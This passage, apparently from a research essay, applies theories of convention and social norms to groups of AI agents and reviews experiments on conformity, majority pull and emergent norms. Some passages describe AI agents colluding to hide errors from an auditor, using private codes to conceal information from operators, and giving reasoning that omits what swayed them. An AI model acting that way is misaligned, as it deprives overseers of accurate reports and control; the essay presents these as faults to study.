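In Enoch's terms, peers who are right about the file have shown the agent a reason that already existed. Anyone who still needs the file needed it before any of the nine peers spoke. The agent adds the peers' opinion to its own evidence, whereas with a pre-emptive reason, it would have to set some of that evidence aside.

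### Keeping in step

Other agents' behaviour can matter to an agent even if they know nothing it doesn't. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis traced this to problems in which each person wants to do whatever the others do. For example, suppose two agents exchange records containing dates, and 03/04 could mean 3 April or 4 March. Each agent gets 2 if they use the same format and nothing if they don't. The first number in each cell is the agent's own payoff.

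| | The other writes the day first | The other writes the month first |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent writes the day first** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **This agent writes the month first** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

For Lewis, a regularity in a recurring situation of this kind is a convention if people conform to it, expect the others to conform, and prefer to conform provided that the others do. There must also be an alternative regularity that they would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it. All this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. People don't need to have agreed on anything, because each of them can often predict from precedent alone what the rest will do.

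Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's next partner writes the day first. Writing the day first is then worth $2q$ on average, and writing the month first is worth $2(1-q)$, so the agent should write the day first if $q$ is above 50%. If its user's preference adds 0.5 to the value of writing the month first, the agent should still write the day first if $q$ is above 62.5%.

If the partners switch to the other format, $q$ falls towards zero. The agent then loses its reason to write the day first and gains an equally strong reason to write the month first. The ten years of day-first dates mattered only as evidence of what the next partner would do, and better evidence has replaced them.

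The other agents are like the grocer. By using a format, they trigger the agent's standing reason to make itself understood, whether or not they intend to. An agent that writes only for its own user has no such reason, even if a thousand other agents use the format. Other considerations can also outweigh the reason. For example, two agents that use a private code to hide information from their operator need to use the same code to understand each other, but they shouldn't be using one at all.

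### Joint commitment

Conventions don't explain why people feel entitled to complain when someone drops out of a shared activity. In *Walking Together* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert compares two people who happen to be walking side by side with two who are out for a walk together. If one of the second pair strides ahead without a word, the other may call her back and expect an apology, which a stranger who happened to be walking beside her could not do.

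Gilbert explains the difference in terms of a *joint commitment*. Each person openly expresses that she is ready to commit herself, together with the others, to doing something as a body. Once they all know that everyone has done so, the commitment is in force and nobody can cancel it alone. Each person owes it to the others to do her part and is entitled to demand that they do theirs. So a walker who has lost interest still has a reason to go on, or at least to ask whether the other would mind turning back.

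The obvious objection is that people can commit themselves to terrible things. Suppose five AI agents agree to hide one another's errors from an auditor, and one of them then finds an error that could harm a patient. Many philosophers would say that a promise to do wrong gives no reason to keep it. Gilbert holds that a joint commitment creates an obligation between the parties whatever its content, but that this obligation isn't a moral requirement and can be overridden. On either view, the agent should report the error. The two views differ over whether it owes the other four anything, such as advance notice. It seems more natural to say it owes them nothing, because they had no right to ask for its silence.

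Joint commitment fits some groups of AI agents better than others. Agents that have drifted into a common routine haven't expressed to anyone a readiness to commit together. An agent that starts up tomorrow and finds a note reading "we all check each other's work" hasn't either, because the note records what earlier agents agreed. The new agent can join them by saying so, but sharing their weights and instructions doesn't make it a party to their agreement.

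### Benefits and burdens

An agent that has promised nothing may still be taking advantage of others. H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that when people restrict their freedom for a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed the idea into a principle of fair play. If the tenants of a building take turns clearing snow from the path, a tenant who uses it every morning but never shovels is treating the others unfairly, even if he never agreed to the rota.

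Robert Nozick objected with a story in which you live in a neighbourhood with 364 other adults. They set up a public address system and assign everyone, including you, a day on which to entertain the rest with music, jokes or news. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick thinks it absurd that you should have to give up your day because other people chose to give you a benefit you never asked for.

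A. John Simmons distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving one. To accept a benefit, you must either try to get it or take it willingly and knowingly. Nozick's listener did neither, since the broadcasts reached him anyway. George Klosko replies that some benefits bind people who merely receive them, provided that everyone needs the benefit, it is worth the burden, and the scheme shares the burden fairly. Defence against invasion might meet these conditions, but jokes broadcast over a loudspeaker do not.

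An agent that searches a shared file of bug fixes and uses three of them has accepted a benefit. If the agents that use the file have a practice of adding fixes they discover, fairness seems to call for this agent to contribute too. An agent whose developer pasted the same file into its instructions has received the benefit without choosing to. It is less clear whom an agent would wrong by using the fixes and contributing nothing. Writing up a fix takes computing time that some user paid for, so the users of the contributing agents may be the ones wronged. If so, users' interests also limit what fairness can require, since an agent shouldn't repay other people's agents with its own user's confidential data.

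### What others expect

Fair play requires a shared enterprise with real benefits, but people follow many rules that have no such basis. Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) calls such a rule a *social norm* when enough people know it and prefer to follow it provided they have two kinds of expectations. A person has *empirical expectations* if she believes that enough others follow the rule. She has *normative expectations* if she believes that enough others think she ought to follow it, and perhaps that they may punish her if she doesn't.

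A guest who brings wine to dinner may meet both conditions. If she learns that nobody else brings anything, the first fails, and she may stop even though everyone still says that guests should bring something. If she learns that people bring wine only because they have some to spare, the second fails, and she may still bring wine, but only because she likes to. On Bicchieri's account, people are willing to conform to a norm only if certain conditions hold, so a norm can exist without anyone following it. With Lewis's conventions, by contrast, expecting others to conform is reason enough to conform.

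Both kinds of expectation may be wrong. Every guest might privately think the custom is a nuisance but assume the hosts value it, while the hosts wish people would stop. A guest who keeps it up then has a motivating reason that rests on a mistake. AI agents can make the same mistake if each posts its approval of a rule because the others have.

Even accurate expectations may not give an agent a normative reason. Enoch points out that many practices give their own kind of reason. Chess gives you a chess reason not to move your king into check, and a code of masculine honour may give you an honour reason to challenge a man to a duel. You can still ask whether you have any *real* reason to do either. Enoch compares a legal reason to an imaginary friend, who is a friend in a sense, though you can have one without having a real friend.

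A social norm therefore gives an agent a reason only if it connects with something else that matters. Breaking the norm may hurt somebody, upset a useful arrangement, or bring a penalty. The penalty does give a reason, but it is the same kind that the dictator's son gives.

### Sorting conduct into acceptable and unacceptable

Someone has to impose penalties, and it isn't obvious why anyone would. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2011) models the problem with one seller and two buyers. Suppose each sale brings the seller 10 and costs 6 to carry out properly, so the seller earns 4. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If the seller values next period's profits at 90% of today's, losing one buyer for that period costs 3.6, and losing both costs 7.2. A boycott therefore deters cheating only if both buyers join it.

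The buyers disagree about what counts as cheating. One objects to late deliveries and the other to poor packaging, and neither can observe the other's reasoning. A buyer who boycotts over packaging may be the only one to do so, and then she gives up a useful purchase for nothing. The buyers therefore need an institution that they both consult to classify each of the seller's actions as wrongful or not. The institution doesn't need police. In medieval Iceland, an official called the Law Speaker could settle what the law was, and private citizens enforced it.

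This gives a buyer reason to punish conduct that she doesn't mind. She joins the boycott over late deliveries because that helps maintain an arrangement that will protect her from poor packaging. If she stays out, the others will infer that she no longer supports the arrangement, and the deterrent will collapse. She has this reason only if the institution's classifications match her own often enough to make taking part worthwhile, and only while she expects the other buyer to follow them too.

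*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) derives from this the features such an institution needs. Its classifications must be public, clear, consistent, stable, and general enough for people to predict how it will treat new cases. It must also reason impartially and hear evidence from those it affects. Agents could meet some of these requirements with a shared rule file and an agreed way to resolve disputes about it.

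One worrying feature of the model, which Hadfield and Weingast mention in a note, is that the institution has to protect only those whose help is essential for enforcement. A group of AI agents can punish its members without any user's help, by refusing to share information with them. Its rules could therefore be clear, stable and well enforced while ignoring users entirely. Each agent would still have a self-interested reason to comply with these rules, even though users would have good reason to object to them.

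### Appropriateness and the newcomer

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, explain conventions and norms without supposing that anyone calculates payoffs. In their model, a person or an AI system acts by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. A convention is behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Leibo and colleagues give a test for this, in which $o$ is what an actor observes, $m$ is its memory, $z$ is what it calls to mind, and $a$ is its usual response. Edit the memory so that everyone, including the actor, responded differently in the past, and call the result $m'$. The actor is sensitive to convention if

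$$p(a \mid z(o, m')) < p(a \mid z(o, m))$$

and if it now prefers the substituted response. For instance, an actor that remembers people greeting one another with "duck duck duck" instead of "hello" should start saying "duck duck duck".

An agent governed only by the weight of precedent behaves differently from Lewis's agent when the precedents are out of date. Both may have a thousand day-first dates in memory and then read one reliable message that everybody changed format this morning. Lewis's agent switches at once, while the other might take a long time to change.

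Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when a widely shared and conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. The disapproval need not reach the offender. If you hear your friends condemn something the president did, you learn what they think a president should do. The theory describes which behaviour a community treats as appropriate, and they accept that such standards can stabilise bad behaviour. Duelling was once appropriate in this sense. The theory can therefore explain an agent's motivating reasons, but it doesn't show that the agent ought to conform.

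They also expect norms to evolve among machines that talk to one another in ordinary language. Machines might punish each other by restricting access to data, computing power or the network. If humans could not express disapproval in a way that affected the machines, those norms might drift from human values.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms, as long as they can tell which actions express disapproval. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a small language model in the newcomer's position. It answered difficult exam questions alongside two established agents, whose answers it could use to improve its own. The established agents shared their answers only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and otherwise replied "No response." With only a memory of the last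 ten debates to help it, the newcomer mostly failed to learn the rule, even when a frontier model replaced the small one. It did much better when a separate component edited its messages to fit the community's.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best tended to copy most. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the component inferred that every message also needed a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

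Copying everything is a sensible precaution if it has no downside, so this result alone is weak evidence of confusion. A further experiment gave copying a downside by limiting newcomers to 200 words, so that copying an established agent's habit, such as writing a sonnet before each answer, left fewer words for the answer. Children in comparable studies copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the newcomers went on copying. Both their accuracy and their compliance with the real rule fell steeply, by more than half with the best-performing model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models are good at mimicry but can't tell which behaviour a community enforces. They suggest designs that check whether the others would have refused to answer if a given habit had been missing.

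*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and argues that systems built on optimisation can't recognise norms, however capable they become, and that humans must therefore keep all responsibility for normative judgment. The newcomers' failures show only that particular designs confused habits with rules, and the components that attended to disapproval copied somewhat less.

### Acting on a reason or copying

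In *Reasons in Action v Triggering-Reasons*, a reply to Enoch, Rodriguez-Blanco asks how a rule external to an agent can become part of the agent and guide actions that extend over time. Whatever the full answer, someone guided by a reason will keep adjusting to it. A tourist who crosses the road whenever the person in front of her does may behave exactly like someone who watches the lights, but she will walk into traffic if that person makes a mistake.

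This suggests an experiment for each kind of reason. The experimenter keeps the other agents' visible behaviour the same and changes only the fact that made that behaviour a reason.

| Why the others' behaviour might count | What to tell the agent | What it does if it acts on that reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are probably right | All nine copied one answer | Returns to its own view |
| It needs to match them | Its next partner uses a different format | Switches to that format |
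| It made a commitment | The other parties have released it | Does what it otherwise thinks best |
| It shares in a benefit | Nobody gains from the practice any more | Stops contributing |
| They expect it to conform | They act this way only from personal taste | Treats the behaviour as optional |

A pure imitator would continue the behaviour in every case, because the examples it sees haven't changed. The experimenter should also make changes that don't matter, such as renaming the peers. An agent that drops the behaviour after such a change is probably reacting to the wording of its instructions.

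Acting on a reason doesn't require conscious thought. An experienced driver brakes at a red light while talking about lunch, but she is still acting on a reason, because she would no longer brake if the law changed. Similarly, a model may have acquired a useful habit in training and still be able to drop it when it stops being useful. An agent may also go along with a group partly because it finds the group's view convincing and partly because the transcript is full of examples of others doing so.

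### What written reasoning can show

An agent's written reasoning can be sincere and still not show why it acted. An agent that writes "the others want this, so I should do it" may think that the others know better, that it needs to coordinate with them, that it has agreed to go along, or that they will exclude it if it refuses.

The sentence may also have had little to do with the action. Leibo and colleagues distinguish an actor's thoughts before it acts from the justification it gives afterwards. Following the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, they think people often produce the justification only when asked. For example, worshippers in one Jain ritual in India place a flower on an idol. Some told researchers that they did it to become pure like the flower, some that the scent made worship more pleasant, and others that it meant nothing and was just what Jains do. They could all perform the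 ritual without having settled on a reason.

Language models can do something similar even when they write their reasoning first. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then imitated the examples by choosing A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

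In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But the hint about the professor is the kind of social signal that a message from other agents provides, and someone reading the models' reasoning would usually have missed its effect.

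An agent's written reasoning is still evidence of why it acted. An agent that reasons before it acts produces the action partly from the text it has just written, so that text can be among the causes of the action, unlike an explanation given afterwards. An experimenter can test this by editing the reasoning and letting the agent continue. If the agent has written "I promised the others" and acts the same way once the promise is deleted from its reasoning, the promise was probably not its reason for acting. If the action changes, the sentence had some influence, though the agent may have written it because of something else in its instructions or in the messages it had read.

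## Experiments on populations of AI agents, and records from open platforms

Editing one agent's notes can show why that agent acts, but researchers have to let many agents interact to see what a group produces. The simplest experiment of this kind is the naming game in Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Two agents at a time try to pick the same name. A typical population is 24 copies of one model, with ten letters to choose from. Both agents gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its own last five meetings. Its prompt doesn't mention a wider population, and it gets no extra points when the whole group agrees.

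Llama 2 populations were slow to settle on a letter, but populations of the other three models (two versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 settled about as quickly as populations of 24.

### A bias that appears at the third meeting

When choosing between the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picks M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. Yet populations of these agents strongly favour M. The experimenters traced this to the first few meetings. An agent repeats its letter 99% of the time after a match and switches 97% of the time after a mismatch. These habits apply equally to both letters, so M has no advantage at the second meeting.

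The difference appears at the third choice. After failing to match twice, an agent that played M and then Q returns to M 85% of the time, while one that played Q and then M returns to Q only 45% of the time. From then on, agents meet M a little more often than Q, match on it more often, and keep it.

So single agents are unbiased only in their first choices. Showing one agent those two histories would reveal the bias without a population. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how four models respond to each of the 1,365 possible memories in a two-word game, then used these records to simulate populations. The results closely matched those of real agents. The group's behaviour therefore follows from its members' dispositions and the way they meet, though it could not be predicted from what the agents choose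 alone. Schelling's divided districts follow from his households' rules in the same way.

Group size also affected which word the simulated agents chose. GPT-4o agents initially had no preference between "White" and "African". Among runs that reached agreement, groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. A lucky early match can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as groups grow, leaving a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories to determine the result. Majorities in Condorcet's jury theorem become more reliable with size for a similar reason, although neither word is correct in these simulations.

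Interaction can reverse the preference of individual agents. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory prefer "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". The word a group favours also depends on the model. Choosing between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences. Some groups never agree, such as large Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young".

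### How many dissenters overturn a convention

Once a population had settled on Q or M, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli added agents that always used the other letter. If there were enough of them, everyone else switched. In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can do this. Among AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with.

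The lower figure comes from Llama 3 and amounts to a single agent in a population of 48, but that agent overturned the weaker of the two conventions, which the agents abandoned more readily. Llama 3.1 populations left their weaker convention without any committed agents. The upper figure comes from Llama 2, where a majority of the agents, 16 out of 24, had to push for the change.

Neither case involves authority in the strict sense. The committed agents issue no directives, and the others follow them because matching a partner earns points.

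Each of these populations consisted of copies of a single model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) combined different models, without scripting any of them to stick to its position, and found that the consensus tended to match the stronger model's view. One member may therefore have more influence on the consensus than another, even though each gets one turn.

### A single number for the pull of a majority

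Agents in the naming game gain from matching their partners. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) removes that incentive and covers ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half the agents in a group start with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. The program then picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of its "friends" and the option each supports, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory of earlier turns and are not told to agree.

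In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, and those running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none. To explain the difference, let $m$ be the lead of the first option, meaning the number of its supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then approximately

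$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the majority force. If it is zero, the agent picks at random, and if it is very large, the agent always joins the majority. The formula fits every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against slim majorities.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so that $m$ is 0.2. With a majority force of 0.5, the next agent picks k 55% of the time. That is less than the 60% who support it now, so the lead shrinks on average. With a majority force of 2, the next agent picks k 69% of the time, so the lead grows on average. The threshold is $\beta = 1$, because for small leads $\tanh(\beta m)$ is close to $\beta m$, which exceeds $m$ only if $\beta$ is above 1.

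Above this threshold a lasting majority forms, but it need not include everyone. With a majority force of 2, it levels off at about 98% of the group. Even if all the agents agreed, each would still have a 1.8% chance of defecting when its turn came. That is about one defector per round among 50 agents, but 18 among 1,000. Full agreement therefore requires a stronger force in larger groups, roughly

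$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N,$$

which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, the majority force also weakens as the group grows, so each has a group size beyond which full agreement is very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tried. They compare these figures with the 150 to 300 people who can hold together in an informal human group. ScienceAlert points out that people hold such groups together through relationships, language and shared goals, whereas these agents only read a list of letters.

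### Newer models

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, fitted the same formula to newer models and found no limit for Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Both followed even the slimmest majority, however long the list was. DeepSeek's chat model had a much weaker majority force, about 1.9, but that force didn't decline with group size either.

Itkin's limits mark where the majority force falls below 1 and no lasting majority forms. The earlier limits, from De Marzo and colleagues, mark where a group stops reaching unanimity, which happens much sooner, so the two sets are not comparable.

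| Model | Largest group likely to agree fully | Largest group likely to keep a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | no limit found |

The two studies give different explanations for why older models lose track of the majority. Itkin thinks they have trouble identifying a slim majority in a long list. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the totals, its majority force stopped declining. De Marzo and colleagues report that models count such lists about equally well at any length, and think the social setting of the task matters. Both could be right if GPT-4o can count the list but does so reliably only when asked for a count. Itkin's own check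 suggests this, since GPT-4o did well in large groups when asked only which opinion was more common.

In either case, the agents had no good reason to follow the majority, since there was no correct answer for the others to know and agreeing with them brought no benefit. Conforming was harmless, because one letter was as good as the other, but it shows that a majority can sway a model without giving it any normative reason.

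### Groups that settle against their members' leanings

Following the majority is less innocent when the options mean something. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on matters such as energy and social justice. They added a term $h$ for the model's own bias:

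$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}.$$

The bias acts like extra support for an agent's preferred opinion, so an agent with $h = 0.2$ treats an even split as though 60% supported that opinion.

When a group of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", it always moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, the group could end up with either position, and when 45 did, it nearly always stayed with biological sex classification. De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for a group ending up opposed to its own leaning, whether or not the result is harmful.

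Whether a group can get stuck like this depends on both the majority force and the bias. With a majority force of 2, a bias of 0.2 is too weak to dislodge the opposite opinion once it is established, and about 94% of agents keep supporting it. A bias of 0.3 is enough to bring the group back to the opinion the bias favors. For Gemma, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could leave a group stuck, though "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels" could not. The same was true of 60% of pairs for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. In a check on 20 pairs per model, the theory correctly distinguished the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

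De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds, then removed them. After 35 of these stubborn agents joined the 50 ordinary ones, the group switched to the biological opinion and kept it after they left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The researchers warn that small numbers of hostile agents can change a population's opinion, but 35 is not a small number next to 50, and the practical danger depends heavily on the topic.

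These groups are more than aggregates. No agent remembers the intruders, but their actions still affect each agent through the list of opinions it reads. An agent that joined later would support an opinion it would probably have rejected in an evenly divided group, and its support would help keep that opinion in place. This is a small-scale version of the loop that makes something an emergent social entity.

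The same equations describe a magnet, which stays magnetised after the field that magnetised it is gone, so they don't show that the group has made up its mind. Nor do they show that the group is like a magnet in other respects, since a crowd of people might follow them too. A more informative test is whether the group would adapt, as Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of an agent requires. If every agent began to lose points for supporting k, a group with the goal of gaining points would move to z. Neither experiment can show that a group has a goal, because the majority-force experiments had no points to lose and both names in the naming game always earned the same reward.

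### Majorities that are wrong

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after others in the room had given an obviously wrong answer, and many gave the same answer. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a version of this experiment that Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia ran on AI models. The models always answered three simple visual tasks correctly when alone, but made mistakes when told in the prompt that other participants had chosen the wrong line. Mistakes were more common when those participants were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

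A report that several scientists disagree with you is some evidence that you are wrong, so not every change of answer was unreasonable. But the models could see the lines, and they had made no mistakes when answering alone. The group also existed only as a description in the prompt, so the experiment can test whether a model yields to a reported majority, but not whether agents would produce a false majority themselves.

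Majorities among interacting agents can help or harm. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) distinguishes cases in which an agent switched to a better answer from cases in which it switched to a worse one. Groups with more good switches performed better, and groups with more bad switches performed worse. A single switch could determine whether a group gained or lost from discussion. An agent that resisted every majority would avoid the bad switches but also miss the good ones.

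In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated over 2,500 debates on five contested political topics to see how agents instructed to be centrists come to take sides. Because such topics may have no agreed answer, an agent's move away from the centre is evidence of influence but not of error.

### Going along in public

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tests what agents say when their private opinions conflict with the apparent norm. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discuss a policy such as returning to the office five days a week. The prompt gives 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy and the other four agents reasons to support it. It also tells the 16 why they seem to be in the minority, and that they want to fit in and not be difficult.

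When asked in private, the agents confirmed the opinions they had been given. In the discussion, however, opponents of the policy failed to oppose it 64% to 94% of the time across eight models, with GPT-4o mini at the low end and Kimi K2.7 at the high end. Removing both the remarks about the minority and the wish to fit in lowered the range only to 52–92%.

YS then had one participant admit serious concerns and ask whether anyone else shared them. Among people, a single dissenter can sometimes set off a rapid change. Open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, and in at most 26% with each of the other seven models.

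The experiment is weaker evidence of hidden dissent than its title suggests. The scoring counted neutral remarks as conforming, although a neutral remark doesn't endorse a policy. The same prompt supplied both the private opinions and the social pressure, so an agent that went along may have been choosing between two instructions rather than hiding what it thought. The experiment does show that agents' public statements are poor evidence of what they would say in private. If every member of a collective says it supports a rule, an investigator should ask each of them separately, in a context the others can't read.

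Whether the policy came from the top or only from a hint by colleagues made no significant difference to conformity. This is compatible with the effect of scientists and judges in the line experiment, because a scientist's answer is at least some evidence about a length, whereas a chief executive's order is no evidence that a policy is good. Many of the agents were also conforming already, so rank could not increase conformity much.

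### Punishment that does not support cooperation

A group's expectations have more force if its members back them with penalties. Economists study this with public goods games. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a pool, which grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gains by keeping their own money and still taking a share of the pool. In some versions, players can pay to fine one another after seeing what each contributed. People often fine those who give little, which keeps contributions from falling.

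AI agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) did not follow this pattern, and contributed slightly less with fines than without them at every model size tested. Agents that contributed more received more fines, which gave them a reason to contribute less. The fines were not revenge, since agents fined in one round were no more likely to fine others in the next.

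So penalties alone don't create a norm. These agents could punish but had no shared standard for what to punish. Hadfield and Weingast's institution for classifying conduct is meant to provide one.

Punishing others also uses up the punisher's own resources, so each member has an incentive to leave it to somebody else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) built this problem into a game in which each agent has 20 tokens and decides every round whether to join a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't. Its main result was that models trained to reason became free-riders. These models may have been better at working out that an agent gains by keeping its tokens. If so, greater capability will not by itself produce agents that enforce norms, and may make agents less likely to enforce them.

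### Recognising whom a group obeys

A newcomer to a group with several would-be leaders has to find out which of them the others follow. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) sets this problem in an imaginary farming village called Skymeadow. Chieftains announce which fruit to harvest, and scripted villagers criticise anyone who picks the wrong one. A single GPT-4 agent, instructed to be a good citizen, joins them.

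Some newcomers had an extra component, the normative module. Before the agent acts, the module predicts whether the community would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It then adjusts each chieftain's weight according to how well that chieftain's announcements predict the villagers' criticism, so a chieftain whom everyone ignores soon has little weight.

In the first test, a single chieftain called for apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. The agent with the module still often picked apples when only one villager was present, but almost stopped when there were five, whereas an ordinary agent kept picking them. In the second test, there were several chieftains, and the villagers all followed the same one. At least 90% of the time, the agent with the module picked the fruit that chieftain had named, while the ordinary agent often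 failed to settle on it.

Sarkar and colleagues ran each condition only three times, with small groups. More fundamentally, they decided in advance whom the villagers would obey, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn to recognise de facto authority, but not that agents can create it. It doesn't test legitimacy either. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that the village would do better if everyone harvested the same crop, but the program never calculated whether it did. An agent with this module would follow a harmful chieftain just as readily if the villagers criticised anyone who didn't.

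The transcripts also show why agents' stated reasons should be treated with care. One morning an agent called Alice urged the village to remember the elders' teaching and diversify its harvest. Two others agreed, but all four agents then picked the same fruit, bananas.

Learning was easier in Skymeadow than in Wynn and colleagues' later experiment, because villagers said plainly what a newcomer had done wrong. An earlier paper, *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), took the more direct approach of giving agents components for creating, spreading, evaluating and obeying norms, and norms appeared. This is useful engineering, but it doesn't show whether agents without those components would develop norms.

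### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed about 148,000 of them for a month. They found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on norms specific to their communities, and enforced those norms across community boundaries.

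This enforcement, which was absent from the naming game and the majority-force experiments, is better evidence of norms than any amount of agreement on a letter. However, a month is too short to show that the norms lasted. It is also hard to tell where they came from. Agents interested in poetry may join the poetry forum and write alike because they were already similar. Language models have also been trained on many online discussions in which people rebuke one another for breaking rules, so the agents may be reproducing that behavior. A researcher could test these explanations by putting new agents into an empty forum with the same name and description.

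The votes raise similar doubts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in comparable human systems. Agents might be copying one another's judgments, or the site might show popular posts first and agents vote on whatever they see. Giving randomly chosen new posts an extra upvote would separate the influence of earlier votes from the quality of the post, because the chosen posts would be no better on average than the rest.

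People can influence what agents post on Moltbook, even though agents hold the accounts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users in the interaction loop, which is true only of the account holders. Some agents are personal assistants running on software called OpenClaw, and their owners can tell them what to post. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed database containing millions of API keys, the credentials that let software act for an account. The report's title calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". A post that demands something on behalf of all agents may therefore be the work of one person. Meta bought the site in March 2026, so later changes in its customs may partly reflect the new ownership.

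For these reasons, researchers can use Moltbook to decide what to look for, but they can seldom use it to learn why something happened. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, the experimenter knows exactly what each agent read, but the agents had little to do except choose a letter or a word.

### Long-running worlds

Some projects try to give agents a wider range of activities while keeping a complete record of what they do. In AI Village, a public project that the group AI Digest began in 2025, a handful of agents have their own computers and a shared chat, and they work for days or weeks on goals such as raising money for charity. Because the organisers choose these goals, the fact that all the agents pursue the same one is not evidence that the group has formed a goal of its own, though the agents may still decide for themselves how to divide the work.

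*TerraLingua* (2026) gives its agents more freedom. They live on a grid, where they move, gather and trade energy, talk, reproduce and eventually die. They can also write texts that outlast them and that other agents can read and change. The study reports cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and families of texts in which later versions build on earlier ones.

The turnover makes this a better test of persistence than a month of activity on Moltbook. If a rule survives in a text after its author has died, and agents born later follow it, the rule has outlasted the members who made it. The text's survival alone doesn't make the rule a norm. Another AI system, the "AI Anthropologist", analysed the agents' behaviour, so what counts as a norm or a government depends partly on how that system interprets the transcripts. People could check a sample of its judgments without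 first seeing its conclusions.

The researchers also designed the scarcity that makes cooperation worthwhile. Agents might share energy because they are following a written instruction, because others would shun them if they didn't, or because each has worked out that sharing benefits it. To test whether the text causes the sharing, researchers could hide it from half of the newborn agents and keep their surroundings otherwise the same. If both halves shared equally, the text would only describe what the agents do anyway. If only the agents who had read it shared, researchers could change the instruction and see whether they still obeyed.

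## The agents' message board of July 2026

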